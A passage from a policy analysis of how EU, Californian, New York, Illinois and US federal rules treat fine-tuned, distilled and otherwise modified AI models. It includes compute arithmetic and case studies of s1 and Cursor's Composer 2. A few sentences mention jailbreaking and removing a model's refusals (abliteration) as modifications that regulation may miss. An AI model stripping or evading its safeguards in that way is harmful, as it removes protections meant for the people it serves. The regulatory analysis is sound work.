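Article 25(4) separately requires anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Commission page shows an exemption for free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could sign an agreement with every company that downloads the weights and builds a recruitment tool. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one for first providers. CERRE therefore finds it unclear whether a company that has forbidden high-risk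 changes must still help when someone uses its system as a component of a high-risk one.

The modifier appears to have no direct duty to tell the first provider about the change. It is also unclear whether a provider must monitor what its customers do, which may be impossible if thousands of them use its system through an API.

### Fine-tuning a model to screen job applicants

Suppose a company downloads the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples and fully fine-tunes it on 20,000 old job applications with recruiters' ratings. If each is about 1,500 tokens long, that makes 30 million tokens, and the training takes

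6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The one-third threshold is about 170,000 times higher, so the company is almost certainly not the provider of a new general-purpose model. It then adds a web page where employers upload a job description and CVs and get a ranked list of candidates. Once it sells this product under its own name, it is the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III includes recruitment.

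The company must now show that the whole product meets the high-risk requirements, including the parts that depend on someone else's pre-training. It can carry out the conformity assessment itself, since biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor. But it must also address questions that do not arise under the rule for models, such as whether the rankings are fair to different groups and whether a recruiter can sensibly overrule them.

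The legal route depends on what the company started with. If it downloaded only a model, it has built a new system and is the provider under the ordinary definition in Article 3. If it started from another company's general-purpose system, it becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c). In CERRE's example of the second route, a company does no fine-tuning. It sends CVs and a carefully written prompt to a chatbot through an API and gets back a shortlist. This company has as much responsibility as the one that trained on 20,000 applications.

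The same fine-tuned model could also go into products that are not high-risk. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which Mayer Brown summarises. Under the draft, three recruitment tools that could run on identical weights are treated differently. A tool that ranks and filters candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision. A tool that writes job descriptions may be exempt if a person has already chosen the required qualifications, but it is high-risk if it chooses them itself. A tool that looks for discriminatory wording in job adverts is not high-risk.

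An employer that alters the screening tool as the retailer did in CERRE's example becomes the provider of the altered version. The company that sold the tool remains responsible for the version its other customers use and must give the employer the documents and access needed for a new assessment.

### Why the definition does not apply to models

Article 3(23) covers only changes to AI systems, and its tests cannot be applied to changes to a model. The provider of a general-purpose model does not carry out a conformity assessment of it, so there is no list of planned changes to compare with. The high-risk requirements do not apply to models, so a change cannot affect a model's compliance with them. A model also has no intended purpose in the legal sense, because the Act defines the term as the use for which a provider intends a *system*. By contrast, a general-purpose model must be able to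 do many different tasks.

Even so, specialists apply the term "substantial modification", which comes from the rule for systems, to models too. Endal and colleagues do so while noting that the Act never explicitly mentions substantial modification of general-purpose models. They cite the researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who count distillation and some forms of jailbreaking as substantial modifications of a model.

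Endal and colleagues leave open whether Article 25's risk-focused approach should also apply to models. It could catch cheap modifications that make a model more dangerous. But regulators would need a baseline, and most general-purpose models have no safety assessment that could serve as one. Models with systemic risk do have such assessments, so the idea is more practical for them.

The rule on changes to high-risk systems does not cover inexpensive but dangerous changes to models. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the weights has not supplied a system for any high-risk use. A derivative that is much better at breaking into computers is not high-risk for that reason either, since Annex III does not list hacking as a use. The rule depends on what a system is for and how well it meets the requirements for that use, so a large gain in general capability may have no effect on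 its classification.

### General-purpose systems and AI agents

General-purpose systems, such as office chatbots, cause a similar problem because most have never had a conformity assessment. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and experience. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The same question arises if university teachers use a chatbot to write sample answers and then grade exams against them by hand. If the threshold is too low, a great many ordinary users could become providers.

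The Commission's draft guidelines address part of this by taking into account how the provider describes the system. According to Mayer Brown, a system presented as broadly useful, without excluding high-risk uses, counts as intended for those uses and is therefore high-risk. Chatbot providers would have a strong reason to exclude such uses in their terms, because the right wording could both keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category and free the provider from helping a customer that ignores the terms. CERRE wants guidance on where these exclusions must appear and whether providers must back them up with technical safeguards.

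The intentions of a seller or customer are harder to identify when the system is an agent, which plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. An agent might start assessing job applicants as a step in a larger task, although nobody set it up to do so. Article 25(1)(c), however, is written for cases where someone changes the system's purpose. CERRE recommends that the AI Office explain how the article applies to agents and how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation using it.

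CERRE proposes lists of ordinary updates that do and do not count as substantial changes, similar to the EU's existing guidance on medical software. The guidance would cover fine-tuning, distillation, new tools, revised prompts, weaker filters and changes in human oversight. It would include many of the changes that the rules for models leave out. CERRE would also allow numerical performance thresholds where feasible, provided they do not favour one technology over another. These would resemble a capability trigger, but would be based on how well the system does its particular job.

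CERRE wants most routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that companies do not put off improving their systems for fear of another assessment. Its series of papers had support or input from companies that would benefit from this, including Apple and Microsoft, though CERRE says the companies are not responsible for the content. CERRE acknowledges that many small updates could add up to a large change. It suggests that a periodic check of their combined effect could address this, though the check would mean extra work for providers.

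### Missing guidance and later deadlines

The Commission appears not to have published guidance on substantial modification. In June 2026 CERRE described the AI Office's guidelines as forthcoming. Mayer Brown's review of new guidance at the end of July covers classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but not substantial modification. The closest substitute may be the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification very similarly. Under that draft, whether a software update is substantial depends on whether it creates or increases risks that the original assessment did not anticipate.

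*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For safety components and other systems covered by EU product laws, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

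Systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could launch its screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the tool is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same. The European Union did not define a significant design change or say how it differs from a substantial modification, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning the tool on newer applications would end the exemption.

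## How California, New York and Illinois count a modified model's compute

California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three use a compute trigger of 10²⁶ operations. A company that modifies someone else's model needs to know whether the base model's training counts towards that threshold, and whether it is legally the developer when another company did most of the training. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill with separate rules for derivative models, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that followed have no such rules, and it is debatable how they apply to a company that modifies a model.

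### The bill California's governor vetoed

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill, SB 1047, as a stricter version of the law California adopted a year later. Under the archived text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model would have been a "covered model" if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. A state agency could have changed both compute thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

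The compute threshold was harder to meet than the $10 million cost threshold. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10²⁵ cost $30 million, so the price of computing would have had to fall by two-thirds before the cost threshold made any difference.

Below those thresholds, a modified copy was a "covered model derivative" and remained the original developer's responsibility. Derivatives also included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning. An abliterated copy of a covered model would have counted as a derivative, because the bill's definition of a post-training modification included removing safeguards.

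The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and any derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm. The developer also had to explain in its safety protocol how it tested for the risks of later modification. It had to be able to shut down derivatives only if it controlled them, so it did not have to recall copies that others had downloaded.

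The definition of a fine-tuned derivative appears to contain a drafting error. It covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At the price above, $10 million buys 10²⁵ operations, so a literal reading excludes almost every fine-tuned copy. The drafters probably copied the cost condition from the definition of a covered model without noticing that it had the opposite effect here.

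### SB 53 and the meaning of "the person has used"

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, has no separate category for derivative models and no training-cost test. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (much the same idea as the EU's general-purpose model) trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). This total includes "the original training run" and the compute for later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other "material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

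A company that updates its own model adds the compute used for the update to the compute used for the original training. A lab that pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later spends 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has made a frontier model, because the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the threshold this way, as does Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which describes the compute as cumulative.

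The wording also seems to count a base model's compute toward a derivative made by a different developer. California did not limit "a preceding foundation model" to the same developer's models, and it did not specify who must have carried out "the original training run." One could argue that the phrase "the developer" assumes one company does everything, but the broader reading is more natural.

However, the duties apply to a "frontier developer", which California defines separately as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that downloads finished weights has not, in the ordinary sense of the word, "used" the computing power that trained them. Its modified model could therefore be a frontier model without the company being a frontier developer.

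A regulator could answer that these words are about timing. "Intends to use" brings a developer under the law when a training run starts, before the run reaches 10²⁶ operations, and the clause may have no other purpose. The computing power must also meet the specifications in the definition of a frontier model, which count the computing power used in the original run.

The narrower reading still seems better, because the alternative has odd results. Suppose a lab releases the weights of a base model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a student briefly fine-tunes them. If the base model's compute counts toward the student's total, the student is a frontier developer who must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state. The legislature's findings include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so it seems unlikely to have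 intended this result.

The definition refers to one preceding model, so it is unclear whether someone who merges several models must add together the compute used to train each one. In distillation, the developer modifies only the student model, so, as under the EU's guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't appear to count.

Capabilities matter only once the law already covers a developer. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. California largely leaves the meaning of that phrase to the companies, and each large developer explains in its framework when a change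 is big enough to require a new report. The phrase is unrelated to the EU's rule on AI systems.

A highly capable derivative that took little compute therefore falls outside SB 53. The legislature recognized this kind of gap, finding that models from smaller companies or models that are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

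California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both are difficult with inherited compute when the base model's developer has not published its compute figures. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to make any change.

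### New York's lost clause on distilled models

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distillation explicitly. The version that Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares with California's law defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The second was a model produced by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

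An earlier draft from the New York State Legislature had no $5 million condition in this clause. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This came close to a capability trigger, since someone would have had to compare the two models' capabilities to know whether the clause applied.

The clause would have affected fewer outsiders than it appears to, because the Act's duties applied only to large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have made a frontier model without being a large developer. The clause mattered most to big laboratories, which often distil a flagship model into a cheaper version and sell both.

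New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole original article and inserts a new one that doesn't mention distillation. The Senate's print, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains the same repeal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new article, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations under the ordinary count.

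New York's replacement definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" follow California's almost word for word, so they leave the same uncertainty about what "the person has used" means. That may be easier to resolve in New York, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act and could use them to explain how developers who modify a model should count compute.

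New York also defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Two firms that agreed to split a training run, with one making the base model and the other finishing it, might therefore count as one developer that had used all the compute. The definitions in California's SB 53 have no equivalent. They do cover affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but the law combines only their revenue.

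New York's Act also gives original developers some protection. In a dispute over blame for a catastrophe, a large frontier developer may argue that another person was responsible. That person could be someone who modified its model, though the Act does not mention modifiers in this provision. SB 1047 would have made this argument harder by giving the original developer its own duty of care over derivatives.

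### Illinois leaves out a few words

Illinois counts compute the same way in SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the total under the enacted law includes the original training run and any material modifications to a preceding foundation model.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version that passed the first chamber) defines the developer slightly differently. A frontier developer is a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power" that meets the threshold. The definition omits the words "the person has used, or intends to use". Without those words, and because the threshold includes the original training run, it is easier to argue in Illinois that the base model's compute counts toward a modifier's total.

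The Illinois legislature may not have intended any difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized", and the definition may be shorter only because the drafters tidied the wording. But anyone who modifies a model and relies on California's definition would be taking a risk in Illinois.

### One startup under the three laws

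Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to modify it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold, although the startup performed only 18% of the operations.

| How the compute counts | Frontier model? | Is the startup a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the startup's own compute counts | No | No |
| The base's compute counts for the model, but not for the startup | Yes | No |
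| The base's compute counts for both | Yes | Yes |

The middle row best fits the wording in California and New York, and the last row is a serious possibility in Illinois. The company that made the base model is not a frontier developer on any of these readings, because it used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations. In the middle row, the modified model is therefore a frontier model, but nobody is responsible for it under the law. To be certain of coverage in all three states, the startup would need to use more than 10²⁶ operations of its own, over five times as many as it did.

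SB 1047 would probably not have covered the startup either. Its fine-tuning rule applied only if the base was already a covered model, and the startup's base was below 10²⁶. The EU's one-third criterion gives the same result, since a third of the base's compute is 3 × 10²⁵.

If the startup is a frontier developer, its duties depend on its revenue. All three states set the threshold at $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Below that threshold, the startup must publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

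Above $500 million in revenue, the startup would also have to publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. New York would require it to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the new office's costs. Illinois would require an annual independent audit. The Illinois framework and audit rules start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A startup with no sales could face these requirements if a large company bought it, because the buyer's revenue would count.

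High revenue does not bring a developer under the law if it has not used enough compute. On the same reading, a company with $50 billion in sales that did exactly what the startup did would be outside the law, since only a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test. A developer that spends heavily on training but sells little now has lighter duties than before.

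A small frontier developer in New York may also face little legal risk, because the Act's penalties for missing reports and false statements apply to large frontier developers. Those penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### The export rule that subtracted the published model

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that came closer to settling how to treat inherited compute. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but exempted published weights. Later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

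That exemption created a problem for companies that slightly fine-tuned a published model and kept the result private. The cumulative total could have brought their models under control even though anyone could download nearly the same weights. BIS therefore set a separate limit on the additional training, but law firms disagree about the figure. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives it as 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total training, whichever is higher. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) gives 10²⁵ operations or 10%.

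The first version is closely related to the EU's rule. If B is the base model's compute and A is the additional compute, then

A > ¼ (A + B) is the same condition as A > ⅓ B.

For the startup's base model, this gives a limit of 3 × 10²⁵, so the startup's 2 × 10²⁵ would not have required a licence. With WilmerHale's figures, the limit is 10²⁵, which the startup would have exceeded. Even then, the control would not have applied if the startup had published its weights or if someone had already published a model with more training compute. The state laws have no such exception for open-weight models.

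BIS was stricter about models that were already controlled. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a controlled foreign model remained controlled after it was fine-tuned or quantised. None of this took practical effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS began rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and told its officials not to enforce it.

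### A federal bill on frontier models

Representative Jay Obernolte's July 2026 bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has no category for derivatives either. Like the states, it counts compute from the original run and from later changes to "a preceding foundation model", and its definition of a frontier developer resembles Illinois's. The startup could therefore be covered, but probably not as a large developer, which would require more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

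The bill differs most in its use of "substantial modification", which means a significant change to a frontier model's deployment by its developer that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include releasing the weights and enabling a new way to fine-tune the model. The definition therefore focuses on the original developer when outsiders become able to change its model, which is also the last time the developer can easily stop them.

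The same term replaces California's "material modifications" in the compute count, where it fits badly because releasing weights takes no training compute. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write more detailed criteria within 180 days of enactment, which might resolve the problem. The department could also raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation, but the bill gives it no power to lower the threshold if smaller models or their derivatives turn out to be dangerous.

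## Two fine-tuned models: s1 and Cursor's Composer 2

s1 and Composer 2 show how much modifications can differ in size. A group of researchers, many of them at Stanford, made s1 in January 2025 by fine-tuning an open-weight model for 26 minutes. Cursor, a US company that sells an AI coding tool, released Composer 2 in March 2026 after further training another company's open-weight model, apparently with three times as much compute as the original developer had used. The compute used to modify the base model was far below the EU's one-third threshold for s1 and far above it for Composer 2, but both models score much higher than their base models on at least one hard test.

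### How the researchers made s1

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that could already follow instructions. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model to generate reasoning and an answer for each. s1 is therefore a distilled model, with Google's model as the teacher and Alibaba's as the student.

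The researchers then removed badly formatted questions and any that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or its 7-billion-parameter version could already solve. From the 24,496 that remained, they chose 1,000 across 50 fields, favouring those with long solutions. Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct, which the researchers accepted because they mainly wanted the model to learn how to reason through a problem. Training for five passes over the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, Nvidia's standard data-centre processors at the time.

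s1 also uses a run-time technique called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and adds the word "Wait". The model then continues reasoning and often finds a mistake in its work. Budget forcing does not change the weights, so a law about models would treat it as a change to the surrounding system.

| Test | Base model | After training | With budget forcing as well |
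|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

Training accounts for 72% to 96% of the total gain, depending on the test. The AIME figures look large partly because the test has only 30 problems. The base model solved 8, the trained model solved 15, and budget forcing added 2 more.

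The two effects in the table partly overlap. s1 learned in training to reason at length, and even without budget forcing it wrote about 7,000 tokens of working per AIME problem. Some of the gain in the middle column therefore comes from extra computation at run time, which the base model would not normally use. When Muennighoff and colleagues let the base model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it still scored below s1.

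The choice of examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the same base model on 1,000 examples chosen only for variety, it scored 26.7% on AIME, the same as with no training. With 1,000 random examples, it scored 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, compared with 7 for 1,000 examples, and gave a score of 53.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 50.0% that the model scored with the selected 1,000. Across these four runs, compute was a very poor guide to how much the model improved.

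A week after releasing s1, the researchers had DeepSeek's R1 model write new solutions to the same 1,000 questions, then trained the same base model on them using the same procedure. Without budget forcing, the new version scored 50.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, against 26.7% for the first. The only change was the model that wrote the solutions, and the EU's count leaves out the compute used to train that model.

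### The compute behind s1

The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, so five passes make 23.5 million. By the usual formula, the training took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (23.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

An estimate based on the hardware is somewhat higher. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so chips running at 40% of that speed for 7 chip-hours would perform about 10¹⁹ operations. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 family on 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the base model. The modification therefore took roughly 1/350,000 of the original compute, or half that if the lower estimate is right.

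One third of the base model's compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 100,000 times what the researchers used. If they could not estimate the base model's compute, the EU's fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would apply, which is still about 3,300 times what they used.

Generating the solutions may have taken more compute than the training. The 59,029 solutions contain roughly 210 million tokens of reasoning. Google has not published the size of its model, but if it used 100 billion parameters for each token, generating the solutions took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With that added, the total would still be less than 1/20,000 of the threshold.

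Whether a capability trigger would cover s1 depends on how lawmakers wrote the trigger. A rule based on the size of the change could well apply, since s1 solved nearly twice as many AIME problems as its base model. But s1 would fall outside a rule based on the level reached, such as the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models, because even with budget forcing it was well behind the leading models of early 2025. In the comparison that Muennighoff and colleagues published, OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 and R1 scored 79.8%.

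Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) needed even fewer worked solutions, though they combined them with reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first had each model try every problem up to 256 times to find those just within its reach and those just beyond it. They then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these borderline problems, and followed this with reinforcement learning on a larger set. They did all this three times, so each model saw about 60 of the stronger model's solutions.

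After this training, the share of test problems that a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher on average. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point. The reinforcement learning presumably took much more compute than training on the 60 solutions, but it is very unlikely to have come near the one-third threshold. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, reaching that threshold would take about 170,000 hours on a single H100.

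### New abilities or latent ones

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the base model already had the ability to reason, because it had seen a great deal of reasoning in its pre-training data, and that the fine-tuning "just activates it". This would explain how 1,000 examples, half of them wrong, were enough to get the model to do competition mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which draws on the same work, is less tentative and treats the result as revealing an ability latent in the weights.

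Researchers have mostly studied this question for reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose p, the model's chance of succeeding on a single attempt, is 1%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is then 92%. If training raises p to 60%, the single-attempt score rises by 59 points, but the score for 256 attempts rises by only 8. A model that had gained a new ability should also do better than its base model when both are given many attempts, because the base model would keep failing.

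*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, longer training increased the number of problems a model solved on its first attempt but reduced the number it solved within 256 attempts.

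Lucky guesses could explain this result, since a model that tries often enough will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind answers to the hardest problems the base model could solve. On one test, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one answer with sound reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning made the base model's good solutions more likely but added no new ones.

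They found the opposite for distillation. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it learned something new from R1. Since s1 is also a distilled model, this is evidence against the idea that s1's training merely activated an existing ability. But DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, and s1's 1,000 may not have the same effect. The vote over 64 answers is also inconclusive, because the most common answer can be wrong even if the right one turns up several times.

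The best-known reply came later in 2025, when Nvidia researchers argued in their paper on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of task and found that it could solve some problems that the starting model failed every time. Cai and colleagues also cite work showing that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result.

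Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, offer an explanation that fits both cases. They trained very small language models from scratch on a simple text game, which let them control exactly how often the models had seen each move. In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed two or three times the player should try a hammer. Reinforcement learning works on groups of attempts at the same problem, and the model can learn to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt in it uses the hammer and wins. The researchers estimated before training how many such groups a run would have, and this number predicted well whether the run would learn to use the hammer. A run with about 35 expected groups had an even chance.

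When the right move was very rare in the training data, none of 90 runs learned it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did. Short training can make an ability look out of reach even if longer training would bring it out. The models in this study had at most 85 million parameters. The number 35 is unlikely to carry over to large models, since it also changed with the learning rate and other settings, but the general pattern seems more likely to hold.

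Some abilities combine simpler skills, and the evidence conflicts on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations if the model already has the separate skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had the separate skills but had never seen them combined did not improve at all. Once its training data included two-step chains, reinforcement learning enabled it to handle longer ones.

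Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the base model. Qu proposes measuring two things before further training: how often the model already produces a complete solution, and how reliably it performs each individual step. If both are high, training amplifies an existing ability. If the model knows the steps but almost never combines them, training may create a new combination, provided that at least a few complete solutions appear for training to reward. If some steps are missing, the model first has to learn them from new data. Qu's experiments used three small models and artificial tasks, and some models that knew every step still failed to learn the combination.

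### What latent ability means for responsibility

If an ability is latent in the base model, the original provider may find it before release. The provider can run each test hundreds of times, as Cai and colleagues did, and try a cheap fine-tuning run of its own. The European Commission excuses original providers from changes they could not have foreseen, but an ability that showed up once in every hundred attempts would be hard to call unforeseeable.

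Repeated testing can still miss rare solutions, though. If a model finds a solution once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 256 attempts has about a 0.3% chance of revealing it. A modifier who trains the model for long enough might still get it to find that solution reliably. Qu similarly distinguishes between a solution that exists in principle and one that somebody could find with a realistic budget.

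An ability that came from a teacher model is harder to assign to anyone. Alibaba could not have predicted which solutions the s1 researchers would train on. Google's model generated the solutions, but Google had no part in the fine-tuning. Only the researchers knew both the base model and the data, so they were best placed to find out what the combination could do.

The modifier also has some responsibility when an ability was latent in the base model. A base model that is right once in 100 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check each answer quickly, but someone who needs a laboratory procedure would have to carry out each suggested procedure to see whether it worked. For that person, a model that is right 60% of the time is far more useful, and perhaps far more dangerous, even if both models would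 score about the same on pass@256.

### Composer 2 and its base model

Cursor's customers use Composer 2 to write and repair software. It works as an agent that can read and edit files, run commands and search the web. Soon after its launch, reports appeared that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed this in a post congratulating Cursor and described Cursor's access to the model as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

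Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. Cursor says it chose this model after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own source code.

Cursor trained the model in two stages. It first continued pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, ending with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a copy of its own product. Cursor updated all the weights and spread the job over data centres in three regions. Calling this fine-tuning in the everyday sense would be misleading.

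| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. The score rose by 25 points on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the daily work of Cursor's own engineers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repair tasks in several programming languages, it rose by 8.6 points using Cursor's measurement of the base model, but by only 0.7 using Moonshot's. A regulator who relied on that test and Moonshot's figure would conclude that this very large modification had almost no effect.

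Cursor gives good reasons to prefer CursorBench, arguing that public tests leak into training data and that their tasks are unusually small and well specified. But Cursor designed CursorBench and trained Composer 2 in the same environment it used for the test, so the base model was at a disadvantage. A capability trigger for modified models would need rules about who chooses the tests and who runs the base model for comparison.

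Cursor's results also bear on the debate about latent ability. During reinforcement learning, the model improved both on average and on the best of several attempts, and Cursor concludes that training widened the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues had suggested that training in which a model acts over many steps might do this. However, Cursor measured improvement from the start of reinforcement learning, after the continued pre-training, so the results do not show whether Kimi K2.5 itself could have solved the same problems with enough attempts.

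### How much compute Cursor used

The main evidence is a statement by Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports him as saying that roughly a quarter of the pre-training came from the base. Digital Applied (2026) describes the same statement as a disclosure of how the compute was split. Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot if the quarter refers to all the training, and more than that if it refers only to pre-training, because Cursor's reinforcement learning would be additional.

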